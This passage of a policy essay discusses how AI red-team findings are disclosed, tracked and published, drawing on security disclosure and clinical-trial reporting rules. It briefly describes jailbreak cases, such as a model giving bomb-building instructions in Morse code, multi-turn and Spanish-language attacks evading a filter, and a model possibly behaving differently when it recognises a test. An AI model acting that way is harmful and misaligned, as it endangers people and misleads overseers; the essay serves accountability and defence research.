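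The researchers followed the usual procedure for disclosing security flaws. They noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, recognised the output as training data on 31 July, and sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August. They published on 28 November, after a standard 90-day wait. They also sent early drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. If they had told only OpenAI, it could have marked the finding closed while the other developers knew nothing about it.

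Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities, told the affected companies and arranged when to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would notify every affected developer at once, allow a limited time for repairs and publish how long fixes took for each model. They say developers currently set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. A clearinghouse should publish half-lives, because average times to fix would repeat the mistake Cobalt describes.

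In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a tool for the first step, getting a report to everyone who needs it. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and government and security bodies, as well as public databases of AI incidents. The forms had 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible categories of harm. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

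Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. Developers said they need more than a model's name to fix a flaw, because Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and is available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Some security researchers worried that reports differing only in a few words of a prompt would flood the system. They suggested grouping reports by similarity of meaning, which is a way of sorting instances into classes.

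In FLARE-AI, a report travels like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool refuses the report and directs the person to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
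3. The software produces a report that other organisations' systems can read automatically. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server.
4. Based on the models the reporter named and the type of flaw, the tool suggests developers, coordinators such as CERT, and incident databases. The reporter chooses which of them receive it.

The design also lets recipients send status updates to reporters and coordinators, so a researcher could learn that a developer had repaired a flaw. Recipients still decide whether to repair anything.

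*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave to later work whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of the people they consulted came from North America and Europe. They also warn that a central channel for unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, which is one reason the tool doesn't store reports centrally.

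### A remediation record for objective A

A usable record of an AI finding would keep the owner, deadline and retest fields from security practice and add fields for the difficulties above. Like a European bank's remediation plan, it would also cover risks that the repair creates. For example, a repaired chatbot might refuse harmless requests, such as a bank employee's request for a genuine fraud warning. The entries below continue the invented exercise.

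| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class of weakness | Harmful requests spread over several messages |
| Instance | Bank-impersonation messages, from the release candidate of a named date |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the safeguards team; 30 days |
| Repair | The filter reads whole conversations; refusal training includes similar ones |
| What the repair leaves | The model can still write such messages if a request gets past the filter and its training |
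| Rule for closing, set before the repair | Instance: at most 4 successes in 200 replays. Class: at most 4 in 200 new attacks |
| Retester | A team independent of the safeguards team |
| Replayed attacks | 2 successes in 200, both with requests built up over several turns |
| New attacks | 14 successes in 200, most of them in Spanish |
| Harmless requests refused | 9 of 500 before the repair, 14 of 500 after |
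| Other objectives | Testers repeated B to L on the retrained model: 5 successes on B, none on C to L |
| State of the instance | Closed |
| State of the class | Open; a named executive has accepted the risk for 60 days while the team extends the filter to other languages |
| Others told | Two developers whose models the same attacks also fooled, and a coordinator |
| Reopen if | The developer changes the model or filter, or someone reports a new attack of this class |

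The rule for closing a finding has to come before the repair. Otherwise, the developer could look at the 14 successes and decide that 7% was good enough. The executive's name and the 60-day limit keep the accepted risk from becoming permanent by default.

The last row would apply often, since companies may release new models within weeks of each other. A developer can run the replays automatically for every release, as OpenAI does with its regression tests. The new attacks take more work, because testers have to think of different ones each time.

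## Who may read the report and what must stay confidential

The remediation record for objective A shows that attacks in Spanish can still get past the repaired filter. This information would be useful to a fraudster, but customers, regulators and the people who might receive the fraudulent messages also have good reasons to want it. Penetration testers and clinical trialists both have settled rules on who may read such details, and the two sets of rules are nearly opposite.

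### Clients, patients and the public

A penetration-test report normally goes to the client in full and to almost nobody else. In its *SAMPLE Internal Executive Summary* (2025), the security firm RSI lets the client copy the report within its own organisation or for a regulator. Any other copying needs written permission, and RSI also treats its testing method as confidential.

Lam (2010), in *Exchanging and sharing of assessment results*, noted that business partners, clients and regulators might ask for proof of a test and its results, and that how much to share could cause a huge debate. One common compromise is a short letter of attestation. According to Packetlabs' *Penetration Testing Letters of Attestation*, the letter often names the company and testers, gives the dates, scope and method, briefly summarizes the findings, and confirms any repairs.

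Some companies disclose less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for one of its marketing products covers the tests performed and their scope, without any findings. Salesforce refers customers who want to know how it handles weaknesses to a separate outside assessment, its SOC 2 report. (The attestation for European banks is stronger, because the authority that issues it has followed the whole test.)

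In clinical trials, anyone may read the registered plan and the summary results, while investigators keep patients' records confidential. Hong and colleagues put their registration, analysis plan and code online. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that drug companies publish protocols, side-effect data and analysis plans, but not the method for making the drug. Readers can therefore check the evidence without being able to make the drug themselves.

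A system card differs from both arrangements. It is public, but the developer keeps the underlying records private, so the people the model could harm see only the evidence the developer has selected.

### What each rule would do to AI reports

An AI developer that copied the security rule could publish a letter saying that a named firm had red-teamed its model in June. This would look respectable because software companies do the same. In ordinary security work, secrecy does limited harm because the client reads everything and bears most of the risk, outside auditors may check the client's repairs, and a patch eventually makes the secret worthless. An AI developer could publish such a letter without any of these protections, and a weakness in its model may have no patch.

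The clinical-trial rule, by contrast, would disclose too much. Trialists publish enough for another team to repeat the study, but anyone who can repeat a successful jailbreak has a working jailbreak. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Here the finding includes the attack, so redacting the method would leave the finding uninformative. Failed attacks are safer to publish, although an attack that fails on one model may work on another.

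Hong and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. They also consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. A red team that attacks a real product can't replace its jailbreaks with harmless ones, but it can separate the evidence outsiders need from the details criminals need, and several groups have proposed ways to do so.

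### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The industry's proposal is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025. It assigns each kind of information from biology benchmarks, uplift trials and red teaming to a group of readers.

| Readers | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the method; participants' background; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
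| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis*; outline of how testers enhanced the model's abilities* |
| Private parties, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities*; training data; private datasets |

The asterisks mark items that may move to another tier depending on the results. For instance, a report should normally name the model, but the forum would withhold the name if the results could help someone cause significantly more biological harm, unless the model is already public. A benchmark report should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely after a patch or after a set time, such as 12 months. If nobody can patch the vulnerability,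 only the time limit would apply.

The forum's public tier leaves out some of what readers of red-team reports most want. Practitioners interviewed by Ji and Shea-Blymyer put the threat model among the essentials, but the forum keeps the full version within trusted networks. It also wants the detailed methods of uplift studies shared only within those networks or kept private. This restriction on methods now looks too strict, at least for trials with harmless materials. The forum later helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, and its representative sat on the board that authorised publication.

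Experts disagreed about how much to disclose about elicitation, the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Many wanted these details to be public, but the forum found too little consensus and suggests publishing the number of hours spent instead.

Letting disclosure depend on the results is harder to defend. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for any single model, but over many models the public would get detailed studies of the safe ones and brief notices about the dangerous ones, so the published research would make models look safer than they are. A developer could reduce this bias by announcing every evaluation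 before it begins, as researchers do with clinical trials, even if it later has to withhold the results.

The tiers reflect preliminary thinking among the forum's member companies and would govern those companies' own reports. A developer that withholds its methods under these tiers can still claim that its model is safe.

### Claims that lose their force

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a way to discourage secrecy. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set rules for papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety often come with the least evidence, and in support they cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an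 average of 40 out of 100.

They sort the claims into five types. The last column is their general assessment, without counts.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence a reviewer needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring guide | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
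| Improvement from training | Safety training cuts toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, reward model (which scores answers during training), test software, original model | Reward model and test software |
| Red-team summary | An external red team found no uplift above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
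| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring guide, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring guide |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

Under the proposal, authors would list every such claim in their paper, state its scope, and request one of three tiers for its evidence:

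1. Public, the default. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring guides and model version, with instructions for rerunning the test. The claim gets full scientific weight.
2. Controlled. If publication would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence. The public gets a summary, the reasons for redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers examined. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
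3. Restricted. If even confidential review is impossible, the authors state the claim and explain why. They may mention it as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the principle behind the third tier "right-scaling" the claim. Like the forum's tiers, theirs determine who reads each piece of information, but they also determine how much a reader should believe when nobody independent has read it.

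They illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper that claims, based on 2,400 prompts, that a model stays below a threshold for weapons uplift. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors hadn't allowed for this in their threshold calculation. They also tested the model without the software that would let it act as an agent, and didn't check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. A reader could work out from the panel's statement, without seeing any dangerous prompts, that about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would be wrong if the judge made errors at the same rate throughout.

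The invented paper also claims in its public tier that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. Any reader can catch the error because both figures are published.

### One claim in three tiers

Suppose a developer had run the trial by Hong and colleagues, set its danger threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate, and announced "no uplift above threshold". The trial found no benefit from AI on its primary outcome, but its results were consistent with an AI-aided success rate anywhere from a quarter of the unaided rate to 2.6 times that rate, so they did not rule out a doubling.

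| | Public tier | Controlled tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer prints | Tasks, plan, threshold and reason for it, model version, results for both groups | Summary of methods and results, reasons for redactions, the panel's statement | The claim, and why nobody outside can see the evidence |
| What an outside reviewer sees | The same as everyone else | The full evidence, in a secure environment | Nothing beyond the printed statement |
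| What a reader can conclude | The trial found no sign of uplift, but a 2.6-fold uplift fits the data, so it doesn't support the claim | The claim is as good as the panel's reasoning; a competent panel would ask the developer to narrow it | The developer believes the claim |

The same data would support the claim "no uplift above threshold" if the developer had set the threshold at a fivefold uplift. A reader who sees only that claim therefore can't evaluate it, even if it is honest.

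The type of test matters as much as the threshold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Their participants worked on computer-based tasks instead of in a laboratory, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a developer that had run both kinds of test could make a restricted claim about the laboratory trial and omit the computer-based one. Readers on the public tier would know that the claim came from a laboratory, but they would learn of the computer-based test only if the developer had registered or announced it.

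Under the forum's tiers, the public would probably see the success rates of both groups, because the forum wants reports to include human baselines. Readers could check the arithmetic but couldn't judge whether the tasks resembled a real attack, since the full threat model and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks. The experts in those networks could judge this, but the forum doesn't ask them to publish an opinion, whereas Vishwarupe and colleagues would require one from the panel they propose.

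Confidential reviewers also need more than the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails to answer dangerous questions. The model may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may forbid an answer. Only a reviewer who can read the system prompt can easily tell which. In the second case, the model would become dangerous if the developer later removed the restriction.

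### Who decides what to withhold

Developers choose the tier, so a developer with weak evidence has an incentive to call it dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that conference reviewers would check each choice and that the panel could move evidence to a more open tier. Hiding weak evidence in the restricted tier would also gain a developer little, because a claim there can't justify a release.

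This reply works for conference papers, but developers don't submit system cards to conferences, so no reviewer could reject one or label it a "Restricted Claim". Vishwarupe and colleagues say AI companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but companies release models without peer review. A regulator or a large customer would have to apply the rule instead, by treating any claim that no outsider has examined as unproven.

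Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and many have ties to the companies they would judge. The proposed panel of five to seven members would exclude academics who had received funding from a leading AI company in the previous 24 months, and members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years. These rules protect independence but shrink the pool further. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They consider a blanket ban on people with past ties impractical and would rather have evaluators disclose and manage their conflicts.

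Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference cycle, each taking 40 to 60 hours of panel time, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. In that time, a reviewer could find that a plausible range extends past the threshold, but couldn't repeat an eight-week trial. To increase capacity, they would share the work among national AI institutes, independent evaluators and universities according to expertise, and let a single reviewer handle material that is confidential but not hazardous.

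Redaction can also hide poor work. If a red team spent only one afternoon testing a model, the developer could withhold the "elicitation details" on safety grounds, and outsiders would not know how little testing the team had done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details that the other two lacked. Safety alone is therefore unlikely to explain every omission, since another company published that kind of detail.

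Navaie warns that exceptions for hazardous information can become a cover for "selective opacity", and proposes a procedure to prevent this. A committee that includes an independent reviewer and normally an outside expert would complete a form for each restriction:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
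- what level of disclosure the committee chose
- when it will reconsider the decision

The committee members would sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a second committee with at least half new members would then review the decision. The log gives critics a decision to contest and the names of the people who made it, but it doesn't show whether the withheld method was any good.

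Charnock and colleagues focus on who controls a report's text, and they describe two recent outside reports. In the first, the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could state the limits on their access and explain how much the redactions mattered. The second was a broader METR report on four developers. METR could publish it without the developers' approval, but the published version lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission.

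To improve on this, Charnock and colleagues would give developers a short period to correct errors and remove sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The limits they cite, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, still allow redaction of "commercially sensitive" information, and a developer could argue that any embarrassing weakness qualifies. Some agreements might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and publish only the assessment's purpose and dates, which would give the public roughly what Salesforce's customers get. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

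Under these rules, the developer in the invented exercise could show different readers different parts of its remediation record for objective A. The public version could state that 14 of 200 new attacks succeeded, that the weakness remains open, and that an executive has accepted the risk for 60 days. An outside panel could read the transcripts and confirm the count. Until the team has extended the filter, the developer could withhold the fact that most successful attacks were in Spanish, while setting a fixed date for publishing it even if the repair fails.

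## Whether reporting standards change what gets reported

The reporting formats for AI red teaming are voluntary, so few developers would face any consequence for ignoring them, or for missing a date by which they had promised to publish their open weaknesses. Medical researchers have worked under similar rules for about 30 years, and others have measured how often they complied. Checklists seem to have made articles somewhat more complete, and public registries let outsiders catch investigators who had changed their plans. But many investigators and companies ignored rules that nobody enforced. They complied best when they needed something from the people who set the rule, such as permission to sell a drug.

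### Antidepressant trials in journals and in government files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials begin, so its files show which outcomes the company meant to report. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with what medical journals published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

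| FDA's verdict on the trial | Journal article agreed | Journal article made it look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs' measured benefit was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

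Missing trials and misleading articles each explain part of the difference. If the 11 misleading articles had been accurate, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. If journals had published all 74 trials but the 11 articles had still been misleading, the figure would have been 66%. The researchers couldn't tell whether sponsors had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

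If an AI developer ran 20 safety tests, ten with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, and published the results at the same rates, its system card would cover about 14 tests. Thirteen would look reassuring, including at least three that had worrying results. Outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's files to compare with the card.

### Journals that endorse a checklist

CONSORT dates from 1996, and more than 600 biomedical journals endorse it, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. Journals typically endorse it in their instructions to authors, which may recommend the checklist without requiring it.

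Turner, Shamseer and colleagues pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than articles in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of these differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% threshold.

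Articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how the investigators hid the next treatment assignment from the staff who enroll patients, which keeps staff from steering sicker patients into one group. This was the largest significant gain. These articles were also about 60% more likely to explain how the investigators generated the random order and chose the sample size. Articles in both kinds of journal described the treatments equally well.

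An 81% relative increase can still leave many articles incomplete. If 30% of articles in other journals explained this safeguard, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would.

The evidence for even this modest gain is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, and journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse it. Four of the five researchers who wrote the summary belonged to the CONSORT group or worked for it, though they acknowledged these weaknesses. They also had too little information to separate journals that checked authors' compliance from journals that only mentioned CONSORT. Dozens of journals have since required authors to submit a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?*

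The review measured how fully authors described their trials, not whether they had switched outcomes.

### Before and after public registration

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but investigators were slow to use it. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), who updated the antidepressant study. They add that many journals that claim to follow the policy still publish trials registered late or never.

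Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

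The later trials still found benefits, but mostly on outcomes other than the primary one. Twelve of the 25 found a significant improvement in some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

However, much else changed around 2000. Heart patients were receiving better ordinary care, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because investigators used placebos about equally often in both periods. They say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

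The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 successes before 2000 were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which treatments can often change without preventing deaths. Only four of the 25 later trials used such measures. But the success rate fell just as steeply in the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 7 of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

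The update on antidepressants supports the same conclusion. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The same method showed that journals had accurately reported only 4 of 37 negative trials of the older drugs (11%).

Registration may have helped get negative trials published. In the update's list of trials, all eight negative trials with a registry number appeared in journals, six of them accurately and two only in a combined analysis with a positive headline. Six of the seven negative trials without a number never appeared. But five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about one product could explain most of the pattern.

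A registry can't expose every kind of distortion. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 older ones. Ten negative trials became positive in print because the articles omitted or switched outcomes, and the researchers could detect this only from the FDA's files. Five more had abstracts that claimed the drug worked despite the negative result. Comparing outcomes could catch the first ten, but catching the other five would require reading the articles closely.

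If registration also curbed selective reporting in AI testing, a larger share of published tests would find problems, because AI developers hope to find none.

### Telling editors about switched outcomes

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, studied what happens when somebody does compare articles with plans. They checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading journals from CONSORT's list of endorsers. They compared each article with the protocol from before the trial began or, if that wasn't public, the registry entry. When an article departed from the plan without saying so, they sent the journal a correction letter.

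| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The investigators in these trials added many new outcomes but declared only 14% of them, although under the CONSORT guidelines authors should declare all such changes. On average, each article contained 5.4 new outcomes that readers would have assumed were planned.

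Some editors misunderstood the rule, and others rejected it. Editors at *Annals* wrote that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. It also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was listed as an endorser.

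The editors had a point that not every discrepancy was serious. The team sent a letter about any undeclared change, and many changes concerned minor secondary outcomes. But 13 of the 67 articles (19%) left at least one primary outcome unreported, which could easily mislead a doctor.

Similar discrepancies appeared outside those six weeks. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared articles in high-impact journals with the results on the registry and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials.

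Public plans let a small team at Oxford find errors that the editors had missed or accepted. But the team had no power over the journals, which made little use of their own power over authors. The *Annals* and the *BMJ* did post the letters online at once, which shows that a journal could correct the public record within days.

### A law and its uncollected fines

The FDA Amendments Act, a 2007 US law, requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing data collection for the primary outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies fall outside the law. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017.

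Results from the first trials under the new rule came due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and at some point for 63.8%. On-time reporting had not improved since July 2018.

Compliance varied greatly among sponsors. The odds that a company complied were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. The odds for sponsors with the most trials on the registry were about 12 times those for sponsors with the fewest, perhaps because the larger sponsors could afford specialist staff. US government trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The deadline seems to have had some effect, because sponsors posted many more results as it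 approached.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but DeVito and colleagues found no apparent enforcement. By 2022, over $5 billion in fines had accrued and gone uncollected, according to the update on antidepressants. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes how the FDA refused a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The FDA's analysis found that 29.6% of eligible studies had no results on the registry, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). DeVito and colleagues found a comparable figure of 36.2%, so reporting may have improved, but the two studies counted different groups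 of trials. The reminders were not formal enforcement, and both articles describe fines only as a possible next step.

FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Eight formal notices for 3,000 trials is one for every 375. At $10,000 a day, a sponsor that was a year late could owe $3.65 million. But even if every formal notice led to a full year of fines, the average cost of ignoring the law would be under $10,000 per trial.

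Companies behaved differently when they needed the FDA's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Companies registered and posted results for all 41 trials subject to the 2007 law. Of the 101 trials outside it, they registered 64% and posted results for 10%. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this happened to one of six, too few trials to prove much.

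These trials are a favourable sample because they supported drugs that reached the market. Companies that win approvals may also have better compliance departments than most sponsors. Still, the difference between 100% and 41% suggests that a regulator's control over a product matters more than a fine it seldom threatens and has largely left uncollected.

| Lever | What it can change | Evidence from medicine | Who must act |
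|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | How fully authors describe their methods | Many studies show modest gains; none is a randomised experiment | Editors who check the answers |
| Public registry | Whether outsiders can notice missing tests and switched outcomes | Good evidence that outsiders can detect changes; suggestive evidence that investigators make fewer | People with time to compare plans and reports |
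| Penalty | Whether ignoring the rule costs anything | Good evidence that an unused fine leaves many results missing; little on what regular fines would achieve | A regulator willing to use its power |

### Who could apply these levers to AI developers

Journals and conferences could require a checklist for research papers, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how much this could improve reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers whose full text they examined, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Of those on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this ability was switched on.

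VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist that editors and peer reviewers would enforce. Under the same proposal, research funders would make disclosure a condition of their grants. Evidence from medicine gives the funding condition some support, since every large heart trial in Kaplan and Irvin's later group was both government-funded and registered in advance. If journals endorsed the checklist without checking compliance, it would probably achieve about as much as their endorsement of CONSORT did.

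A conference's checklist would not apply to system cards, and developers have been slow to adopt voluntary formats. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers' disclosures. Stricter questions could explain part of the fall, but it hardly suggests that developers are volunteering more information. Researchers could test a format such as STREAM the way the Cochrane team tested CONSORT, by scoring reports from developers that do and don't adopt it.

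A registry would need someone to make developers use it. The COMPare team could check articles against trial plans only because the plans were public. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a registry with restricted access, so staff at the national AI safety institutes would have to do the comparison and publish what they find.

Even a public list of tests with only titles and dates would help. Of the 33 negative antidepressant trials that were either unpublished or misreported in journals, 22 were unpublished. Readers could spot a missing trial from a list, but they would need the planned outcomes to notice that the other 11 were misreported. An AI developer could publish such a list without revealing any attack.

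Medical journals got investigators to register by refusing to publish unregistered trials. A large customer could similarly write into its contract that it will accept a safety claim only if the developer registered the test. The payment-card industry already makes businesses retest the weaknesses they repair. But customers will mostly protect their own interests. A bank that licenses the assistant from the invented exercise might insist on tests for data theft and care less about objective A, whose victims could be another bank's customers. Small customers would have little bargaining power.

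A regulator could demand more, but most model releases, unlike new drugs, have not needed prior approval. The FDA can insist on a complete file because a company can't sell its drug without permission. A regulator that first hears of a model when the public does would have to order the developer to hand over its tests after release, and rely on fines if the developer refused.

The FDA's experience shows how to write such a law. Before the 2017 rule, researchers who tried to measure compliance mistakenly included trials that the law didn't cover, because neither the law nor the registry's public data made clear which trials were covered. Once the rule tied each criterion to a field in the registry, DeVito and colleagues could calculate from public data which results were late. An AI law would need to define which red-team exercises count, when each report is due and who is responsible for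 it. Outsiders could then publish a list of late reports even if the regulator did nothing.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's test logs could check system cards as the COMPare team checked journals, by counting the tests the developer ran and how many of them it reported. At that team's pace, checking 50 tests would take 50 to 350 hours. If auditors check only whether the developer has a policy and followed it, they could approve a card that omits every unfavourable test, as long as the policy allows it.

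The auditor would also need the right to publish the count. The COMPare team worked from public documents and had no client, yet journals declined to publish 35 of its 58 letters. A developer that pays its auditor and edits its own system card could more easily block a correction.
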